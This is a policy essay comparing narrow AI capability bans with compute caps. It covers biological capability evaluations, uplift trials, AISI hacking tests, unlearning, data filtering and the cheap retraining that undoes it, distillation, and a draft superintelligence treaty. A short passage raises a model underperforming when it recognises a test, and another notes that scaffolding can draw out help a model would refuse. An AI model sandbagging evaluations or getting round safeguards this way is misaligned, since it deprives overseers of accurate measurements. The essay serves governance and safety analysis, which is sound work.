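A narrow capability ban would do more than this and restrict less than a compute cap. A company banned from building a model that helps novices make biological weapons could still improve its models at translation, programming and most of medicine. A compute cap would hold back all of these.

More efficient training doesn't weaken a capability ban. A model that can guide a novice through making smallpox breaks the rule whether its developer used 10^26 FLOP or a thousandth of that. Voters can also understand the rule without learning what a FLOP is. This matters because Crootof lists public concern and clear, narrow wording among the traits that help a weapon ban succeed.

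The Sanders bill gives up much of this advantage because its main ban applies to systems that are good at many things. It would restrict broadly capable systems used for medical research as well as those used for hacking. That may be the right choice if general ability is itself the danger, as people who fear losing control of AI believe. But the bill resembles a ban on all small projectiles more than it resembles the 1868 ban on explosive ones.

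### Lewis on biological weapons

Even a narrow ban needs governments that want it. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, considers calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". Those calls had increased because American researchers had recently used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*.

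Lewis argues that serious arms control starts from a shared fear, like the one the Cuban Missile Crisis left in Washington and Moscow. He sees no such fear over AI. China has expressed concern about AI as a weapon, but seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development. Lewis suspects it might negotiate mainly to slow the Americans down. He writes that China, in talks on conventional arms, always proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Delegates did much the same with tank weights in 1932, and negotiators could do it again with a definition of dangerous AI.

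He also points to the dual-use problem. Earlier efforts to control biological weapons considered restricting breweries, because equipment that makes beer can also grow germs. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making weapons. Lewis adds that biological weapons are easy to create but hard to use, since a disease may spread back to the attacker, and that AI does not change this.

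He supports this last point by counting only two uses of biological weapons, in a salad bar and a subway car. That omits the plague that Japan spread in Chinese cities during the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The point also weakens his conclusion, because if armies have little use for biological weapons, governments would lose little military power by banning AI that helps people make them. States gave up the explosive bullet when they, too, had little military power to lose by doing so, and most have already renounced biological weapons in the 1972 convention. Fear of infection is also unlikely to deter a terrorist who is prepared to die.

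The dual-use argument is stronger, because governments that don't want the weapons still want the biology.

### Capabilities that states want to keep

States would find hacking capabilities harder to give up, because intelligence agencies use flaws in foreign networks in peacetime and defenders need to find the same flaws in their own. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists other military uses of AI, including intelligence analysis, target recommendations, command and control, and routine office work. She quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and the Chinese five-year plan's call to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". An army that gave up its best AI would have no comparable substitute, whereas in 1868 a plain bullet could do nearly everything to a man that an explosive bullet did.

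The rivals are also unequal. Mahmood writes that American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones by some estimates, and that American policymakers want to extend the lead to as much as two years before negotiating. In his account, past strategic agreements were made either between equals or after the weaker side had decided it could not win. Japan's acceptance of a smaller share of battleships in 1922 roughly fits the second case, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

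Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should use the threat of "throttling" as leverage for a deal in which both sides pace their AI development. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that a country that expects its lead to become decisive and lasting also has little reason to join an agreement.

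### When restraint pays

Mahmood calls this contest a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, reach the opposite conclusion, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Much of the disagreement can come down to what a country gains by racing alone. Some invented scores show how, with higher numbers being better for the country making the choice:

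| Choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 or 3 | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 5, a country should race whatever its rival does, and this is a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because the lone racer may lose control of what it builds, each country does best when both hold back. But a country that expects its rival to race should still race, since racing is then worth 2 and holding back is worth 0.

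The choice then depends on confidence that the rival will hold back. If the probability of that is p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better when p is above two-thirds.

Inspections and penalties can raise p by making a rival's restraint more certain, even between governments that dislike each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust. Daley cautions that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". Inspections therefore don't change a 5 in the table to a 3.

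The value of racing alone probably varies by capability. A country gains almost nothing from being the only one whose chatbots help amateurs make viruses, and its own citizens might be the victims. Being the only country with an outstanding automated hacker is worth a great deal. The value of superintelligence depends on whether its maker could control it, so two governments that disagree about this may also disagree about what they would gain by racing alone. Martin and Kelly's conclusion is therefore most convincing for capabilities that endanger the country that has them.

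Inspections can also reveal more than whether a country is complying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley explains that inspections created opportunities for espionage as well as assurance. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors. A capability ban would make the same worry acute, because inspectors who tested a rival's best model would learn how good it was. Daley thinks a more modest bargain is plausible, in which each side warns the other of major AI development and both continue their work.

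### What American and Chinese experts have proposed

Proposals from unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts avoid asking for bans on the most valuable capabilities. *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wants red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also proposes protections for energy, finance and healthcare systems, and a military hotline for AI incidents.

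The nuclear red lines are bans on use, so both countries could keep a model that can break into a nuclear command network, provided they did not let it do so on its own. They would give up little, because neither government has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war. Compliance would still be difficult to check, because a government might detect an intrusion into its command system without being able to tell whether a person or a program had ordered it. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same phrase for different degrees of autonomy.

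The American and Chinese governments have agreed to less. After Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, the Chinese account of the meeting affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The American account announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. Lonergan does not count this as arms control, because it restrains neither country's AI development and has no verification or enforcement. She compares it to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that can make accidental escalation less likely.

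## Testing a model for a banned capability and removing it

Enforcing a capability ban requires finding out what a model can do. Soldiers could identify a banned bullet by weighing and opening it, but nobody can yet reliably list a model's abilities by examining its weights, so testers give the model tasks and score its answers. This is called a capability evaluation. If testers find a banned ability, engineers must try to remove it without ruining the rest of the model.

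### How a biological evaluation works

Anthropic gives a detailed example in its system card (a public test report) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in 2026. The company's safety policy describes two danger levels. A model reaches the level for known weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the level for novel weapons if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

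These descriptions contain no numbers, so the company had to turn them into tests:

1. The testers chose versions of the model from several points in its training. In one of them the company had removed the safeguards that make the model refuse, because a model that won't answer scores badly whatever it knows.
2. They picked out stages on the path to a weapon and used separate tasks for each.
3. For each automated test of known weapons, they set a mark above which they would consider the result notable.
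4. They ran the automated tests, and experts worked with the model and rated how much it helped.
5. The company weighed all the evidence together and decided which danger levels the model had reached.

Three of the automated tests concerned known biological weapons:

| Test | What the model has to do | Mark | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Plan how to acquire a pathogen, from start to finish | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
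| Virology Capabilities Test | Answer multiple-choice questions that include images | 0.221, the average score of human experts | 0.58 |
| DNA screening test | Design DNA that gets past suppliers' safety checks and still works | All 5 criteria for all 10 pathogens | All 5 criteria for 1 pathogen |

The experts' ratings varied more. The biologists gave the model a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two of the chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for up to 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without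 the model.

No single score settled whether the model had reached the level for known weapons or the level for novel weapons. For known weapons, Anthropic concluded that this was "difficult to say with full confidence" and treated the model as if it had reached the level. It decided that the model had not reached the level for novel weapons, because the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

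### Where to put the pass mark

Anthropic uses its thresholds to pick out results that deserve attention, and a model that exceeds one can still be sold. A legislator would need a threshold above which a model is illegal. Claude Mythos 5.1 exceeded the threshold on one of the long virology tasks by only 0.01, and a change in the testing software can shift a score by more than that. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, the score of Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and that of Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. If the legal limit had been 0.57, the update would have made Claude Opus 5 legal and Claude Mythos 5 illegal.

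A much lower mark, such as the experts' average of 0.221, would avoid that problem because all these models score more than twice as high. But a model that scores well in an examination may not help much in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for an eight-week trial. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

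Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, but the difference could be due to chance. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

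That range runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling, so even this trial, the largest public one of its kind, could not have shown whether a model broke a rule against doubling a novice's chances. By the usual statistical formula, a trial would need more than 600 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent. It would also be slow. This one ended in August 2025, and by the time its results appeared in February 2026, developers had released newer models.

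The amount a model helps an adversary is still a more sensible basis for a ban than its examination score, because the help is what people fear. Researchers call this help uplift, which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines as the increase in an adversary's capability over what other publicly available tools allow. However, the size of the uplift depends heavily on the task. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic set a threshold of doubling participants' scores in its own trials, in which people wrote laboratory plans. Claude Opus 4 multiplied their scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97.

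On biology tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts this result with the laboratory trial. The groups were small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes ten people from fields such as English and philosophy doing the written tasks and 47 with scientific training doing the programming. If a law banned models that double a user's performance, the result of the computer study would be evidence against a model, the result of Anthropic's trial would fall narrowly below the limit, and the laboratory trial would be inconclusive. The studies did not all use the same models, but the difference between digital and physical work probably explains much of the gap in results.

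The definition of uplift has another weakness if "publicly available tools" includes older AI models, because a developer can then compare each new model with the last one. Each model in a series of small improvements might pass the test, even though the final one helps a novice far more than the internet alone would.

### What a poor score leaves open

A test can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, because a model that fails might succeed with different instructions, different software or a larger budget. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives an example. The institute allowed models 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for each hacking task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks within that limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt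 without the limit.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from the person running the model. The best single attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI later received a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the whole attack in six out of ten attempts. It also solved a second simulation in three out of ten attempts, which no model had done before, including the earlier version of Mythos Preview that AISI had tested.

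A regulator could set the budget for a test, perhaps at what a criminal gang could afford. But that amount buys more computing every year, so a model that passed in January might fail the same test in December. Better software around the model has a similar effect, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that such software can sometimes produce help that the model alone would refuse to give.

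Skilled users also get more from a model than unskilled ones. Anthropic's testers found that Claude Mythos 5.1 tended to start with overly optimistic plans and revise them when challenged. People who knew enough to object caught errors that others carried forward. A test with novices may therefore understate what an expert could do with the same model.

Finally, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that a model may underperform in a trial if it recognises that it is being tested. Experts judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but the score alone can't show whether it was a weaker assistant or underperformed because it recognised the trial.

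Outside reviewers raised some of these doubts about Claude Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees that the model probably had not reached the level for novel weapons, but notes that the decision relied on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts. The reviewers estimate that human competitors in one RNA design test had two to ten times the model's resources. They also found no sign that an outside body had checked the biological and chemical assessment before release. By contrast, the maker of the Raufoss round and its critics ran separate tests, and the bullet could not improve afterwards.

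Testers can allow for all this by setting the threshold well below the level they fear. Developers already take precautions on uncertain evidence. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* recounts that Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without being sure that the model had reached the relevant threshold. If this was a false alarm, it cost the company some money and made the model less convenient for honest biologists. Under a capability ban, a false alarm would make the model illegal and could send its developers to prison, so courts would probably demand better proof than the tests can give. This is one reason some people prefer to limit compute.

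### Removing knowledge after training

Developers usually leave a dangerous ability in place and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have also tried to make trained models forget such abilities, which they call unlearning. One method adjusts the weights so that dangerous topics scramble the network's internal activity, while the model handles other topics as before.

A model that has been made to forget a subject can usually relearn it quickly. Someone with the weights can retrain the model on a modest amount of text about the forbidden subject, and the ability returns within a few hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Sometimes text on other subjects is enough. When O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, retrained two such models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, much of the dangerous knowledge came back, so it had apparently been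 there all along. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude that an ability is extremely hard to remove once the original model has it.

### Keeping knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to stop a model from learning the material in the first place. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They had another AI model extract keywords from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological weapons. A strict filter removed any training document containing at least two of the keywords, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a short final stage. In a gentler version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96 per cent.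 Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on a test about biological threats in which they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They also scored lower than an unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions about these threats, though unlearning lowered scores slightly more on those questions. Filtering did not lower scores on general subjects.

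The researchers then retrained the models on the kind of text they had removed, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected after training. Retraining on encyclopaedia articles did not restore any of the missing knowledge.

Filtering did not stop models from using dangerous information they were given. Filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, so a model with web search could look up much of what it had never learned. Unlearning did stop models from using such passages, and models with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than models with only one. But retraining combined with a supplied passage defeated every defence the researchers tried. They also added deliberately false biology to the training text to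 try to confuse the model further, but found no clear benefit.

The models were small and weak by current standards, and the test used fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works only for precise facts found in a small share of documents. Earlier attempts to filter out insults and other toxic language had not reliably made models safer.

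### Better filters, and what they cost to undo

Rathi and Radford filtered out individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, so that a model could still learn from the rest of a page. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the compute. Deleting whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with a thirtieth of the compute. An attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the medical knowledge as for a model that had unlearned it. The filtered models were also slightly worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine.

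*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on filtered text, the model was given one step that made it worse at medicine. For a model with about 1 billion weights, undoing this took 20 times as much text as undoing filtering alone. That was still only 2.09 million tokens, or roughly 0.01 per cent of the model's training text.

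Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, left viral proteins out of the training data of specialised models that learn the patterns in proteins. This made the largest model, with 3 billion weights, clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses but only slightly worse with other proteins. An attacker could restore the lost performance with less than 80 dollars' worth of computing. The researchers estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars.

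These prices leave out the cost of finding the right text, which varies by subject. Viral protein sequences are mostly in public databases. But O'Brien and colleagues note that the collection of biological, chemical and hacking material from which they took their test cost over 200,000 dollars to build, and a terrorist without expert help might struggle to assemble a dangerous equivalent. In that case the filter protects mainly because the data is scarce, and governments could strengthen that protection by restricting access to the most hazardous data.

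All three studies from 2026 found that filtering or suppression had a stronger effect in larger models. Their results differ on how fast the training needed to undo it grows with model size. Rathi and Radford found that it shrinks as a share of the original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that the share rises. None of the experiments used a model close to frontier size, so nobody knows which trend would hold at that size.

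Commercial practice is less ambitious. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers filtered out pornography and private data but postponed filtering for individual harms until future models.

Filtering also has to happen before training starts. If a regulator ordered a company to remove a capability from a finished model, as the Sanders bill would allow, the company could suppress the capability or train a replacement from scratch. Suppression may be adequate while the company keeps the weights on its own servers, because users cannot retrain them. Maiwald and colleagues describe a third method, which concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the network during training so that engineers can remove it later. The company could then give the full model to trusted researchers and the reduced one to everybody else. This could work well under a licensing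 system, but a strict capability ban would make the full model illegal.

### An ability made of mathematics

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Much of this cryptography relies on mathematical problems that an eavesdropper cannot solve in a reasonable time to keep messages and payments secret. The weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics" and have always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

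RSA, a widely used encryption system, shows why this ability is hard to remove, though the companies have not said whether RSA is affected. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding the prime numbers that multiply to make a very large number. A much faster way of finding them would break RSA and be a major result in number theory. To prevent a model from discovering one, a developer would have to filter out material on number theory and algorithm design, and perhaps whatever teaches the model to follow a long argument. No filter could have removed the weaknesses from the training data, because nobody had published them, whereas *Deep Ignorance* dealt with facts that people had already written down.

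Testing would be difficult for the same reason. Examiners can write questions about known viruses because they know the answers, but they cannot write an answer key for a flaw nobody has found. They could test the model on codes that people have already broken, or on codes with deliberate flaws. Success would show that the model was good at mathematics, but not whether it could break the codes now in use.

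If a legislature had wanted to forbid this ability in advance, a ban on any system able to find weaknesses in cryptography would have covered the two companies' models and probably every model that is outstanding at mathematics. A ban on systems "specifically designed" to break codes, modeled on the blinding laser protocol, would not have restricted mathematical ability, but it would have missed a general model that turned out to be good at breaking them.

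A more precise law could list the important algorithms and ban any model that can break one of them faster than the best published method. This would not affect most mathematicians. But nobody would know that a model was illegal until it had broken one of the algorithms, and the developer would have to confess to a crime to warn the public. Some developers would keep quiet, and the weakness would remain for someone else to find.

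The companies' own safeguards are narrower and are meant to stop models from "helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography" without removing the ability. A ban on the ability itself would be hard to word without also forbidding mathematics. Even the narrower rule needs an exception, because cryptographers come to trust a system by trying to break it and failing. A workable law might forbid using AI to develop an attack on widely used cryptography unless the person reports the weakness to those who can repair or replace the system and keeps the method secret in the meantime. Such a law would have permitted the discoveries of 2026 but punished someone who used them to rob a bank. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added a similar exemption to their spyware rule in 2017.

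Anthropic and OpenAI also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an obvious interest in that argument, but two laboratories found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that other developers with similar models could do the same.

### Copies and distillation

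A developer cannot recall published weights, so when it tests a model before publication it has to anticipate every later improvement in prompts, tools and retraining. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can test again next year and withdraw the model if the result is worse.

Keeping one model private may delay the spread of an ability by only a few months. AISI found that GLM-5.2, whose weights are published, got as far on the 32-step network attack as Claude Opus 4.5, a private model released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose weights are also published, did worse than an older and weaker Claude model, so the gap varies.

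An ability can also spread without the weights. In distillation, a routine technique, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Beam's developers trained one teacher for general ability and another for safety, then distilled both into a single model. A competitor can do something similar by sending someone else's model many questions and training its own model on the answers. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes an Anthropic system card that lists distillation attempts among the activities its safeguards are meant to block, along with dangerous requests about hacking, biology and chemistry.

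Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the answers of an existing one, the teacher. Rathi and Radford mention an experiment in which researchers trained a student on the outputs of a model that had unlearned a subject, and the student performed like a model that had never studied it. Distillation can therefore keep an unwanted ability out of the student. But if the teacher still has the ability and shows it in its answers, the student can learn from them what its developer filtered out of the original training text. A regulator who ordered the teacher's destruction would also have to trace its students and any stored answers that could train another, and a developer might not know that its student had picked up the banned ability.

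## Limits on training compute

A limit on training compute takes effect before a model exists, so a regulator would not have to prove what the model can do or remove capabilities from it afterwards. The most detailed proposal is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades.

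### The draft agreement

The treaty begins with a capability ban. No party may develop artificial superintelligence, which the drafters define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the rules that inspectors would enforce are mostly numerical:

- Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a new model, or more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing one further.
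- A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must submit the code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.
- Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type that Nvidia introduced in 2022, must be in a declared site that inspectors can monitor.
- Governments must restrict research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

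The treaty presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors therefore don't have to establish a model's purpose.

The drafters "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system," but they cap compute because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities. They also admit that nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. They set the ban at 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than models near the state of the art in August 2025 had needed, to leave a margin for better methods.

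The 16-chip limit was chosen for more practical reasons. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many, and a lower limit would be harder to enforce. The limit exempts hobbyists, much as the 400-gram limit exempted artillery.

The 16-chip limit also fits the limits on training. A chip's speed depends on the number format, because it can process 8-bit numbers (FP8) about twice as fast as more precise 16-bit ones (FP16). An H100 performs at most about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second in FP8. If 16 of them run at 50 per cent of that speed, which the drafters call realistic but optimistic, then together they perform

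16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second.

An unmonitored cluster could reach the reporting level of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in two years. In FP16, the same runs would take about 15 days and four years.

### One training run and a country's total

At the same rate per chip, a country with a million H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 17 minutes, or about 85 such runs a day. A per-run threshold does not limit how many runs a country makes, just as the 400-gram limit of 1868 did not limit how many shells an army had. The drafters cite a closer match, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited each US and Soviet underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons. Like the compute threshold, it banned whatever was above the limit, whereas the 1868 declaration banned explosive projectiles below it.

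A cap on a country's total compute would resemble the naval treaty of 1922, which limited the tonnage of each fleet. Despite its title, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on individual AI systems above a threshold, not a cap on total compute.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and find that only two include a cap on chip production. The institute's draft treaty would allow, but not require, its governing council to limit yearly production so that no country stockpiles chips and then leaves the treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes production quotas.

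*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a simpler measure, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis think rivals could easily check compliance, because only a few dozen expensive factories make the most advanced chips. A moratorium would stop the world's stock of AI chips from growing but, unlike the naval treaty, it would not give each country a share.

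Some American politicians want to cap only China's total AI compute. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) urged the Commerce Department to consider a country's total AI compute as well as the type of chip being sold. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, would allow chip exports only while American data centres have at least ten times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. In 1922, Japan accepted a limit of three-fifths of American battleship tonnage because the United States also limited its own. Moolenaar's ratio would not limit American compute, and China could still make its own chips.

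A total cap limits how quickly a country could train a forbidden model if it decided to cheat on the agreement or leave it. But it also restricts ordinary use of AI, since the chips that answer users' questions count towards the total. This drawback may explain why most proposals limit individual training runs instead.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

Existing laws use compute thresholds to impose duties on developers, a milder measure than a cap. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have extra duties. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, these include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reports that the duties apply from 2 August 2025 and that companies had another year to comply. California's Transparency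 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Developers above it must report serious safety incidents, and the largest must publish their safety plans.

Both laws use the thresholds only to determine which developers receive extra scrutiny, and neither forbids a model because of its size. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly uses quantities of chemicals to determine which factories receive inspections.

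These thresholds become outdated as training compute grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so more and more models exceed any fixed threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, which it can do without full parliamentary approval, but it had not committed to doing so.

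Better methods make models below the compute threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it. Growing training runs are a reason to raise it, but not under a ban that everyone obeys, because nobody trains a model above the limit.

### How a ban becomes outdated

If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, the rate in the institute's draft, it falls by a factor of 81 over four years. A developer could then obey the ban and still use 10^24 FLOP to train a model that would have needed 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP four years earlier. The larger figure is 27 times what DeepSeek-V3 took.

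Newer estimates of the rate are mostly higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites one of about six times a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, published in August, gives a range from three to sixty. The table shows how much the choice matters:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Starting compute that 10^24 FLOP is worth after four years | Time until 10^22 FLOP does what 10^24 did at the start |
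|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 8.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 1.3 × 10^31 | 1.1 years |

The last column is more worrying for the treaty. Once 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a model as capable as one trained at the original limit, 16 unmonitored H100s can do it in a week instead of the two years the drafters intended.

The highest rate gives a figure far beyond any real training run, so it is a poor guide to four years of progress. The rate also varies widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with similar amounts of compute and finds yearly gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

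A cap on training compute might slow the algorithmic progress that would make it outdated. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two innovations could account for most of the gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2023, and both help large runs more than small ones. If a cap ruled out larger runs, such innovations would save less compute. This finding is partly extrapolated from smaller experiments, so relying on it would be unwise.

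The institute's draft has two remedies. A technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. The treaty would also restrict research into better AI chips, more efficient training, and training spread across many sites. The drafters fear sudden advances as well as steady ones, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

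These research restrictions bring back the definition problem that a compute limit was meant to avoid. The treaty permits work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, and restricts work that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence. A method that helps a medical model learn from less data may do the same for a general model. Officials would have to decide which kind of research it was, as the delegates of 1932 had to decide whether a tank was for attack or defence.

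Checking compliance would depend on monitoring people. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They suggest interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods of this kind. Barnett points out that restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research.

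### What a compute limit misses

A model trained only on biological or chemical data might be dangerous even if its training used far less than 10^24 FLOP. The institute's drafters think that models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far been harmless. Above that level, inspectors could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities, so the compute limit would still depend on capability tests. The treaty is mainly about superintelligence, and a government worried about small biology models would also need a narrow capability ban.

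A training limit also doesn't cover the extra computing time that can improve a finished model. Barnett replies that a dangerous amount may require a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. That answer works if a harmful task needs thousands of chips, but Barnett also says that a few chips can run a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 to train. The weights of the leading open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so some clusters big enough to run these models would go unmonitored under the treaty.

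Distillation is another way round a per-run threshold, since the compute used to train the teacher model doesn't count towards the student's total. According to Fudan University, Anthropic warned in May 2026 that Chinese developers could come within a few months of American models by combining distillation with overseas data centres and gaps in export controls. A worldwide limit would address this better than export controls, because it would also stop American companies from training stronger teachers. Inspectors could look for a teacher's answers in the training data of any run above 10^22 FLOP. Developers could still copy abilities from existing models into smaller ones.

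The drafters concede that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. But everyone could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The navies of 1922, by contrast, had to scrap many of their ships. The technical body could also exempt safe projects above the limit, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

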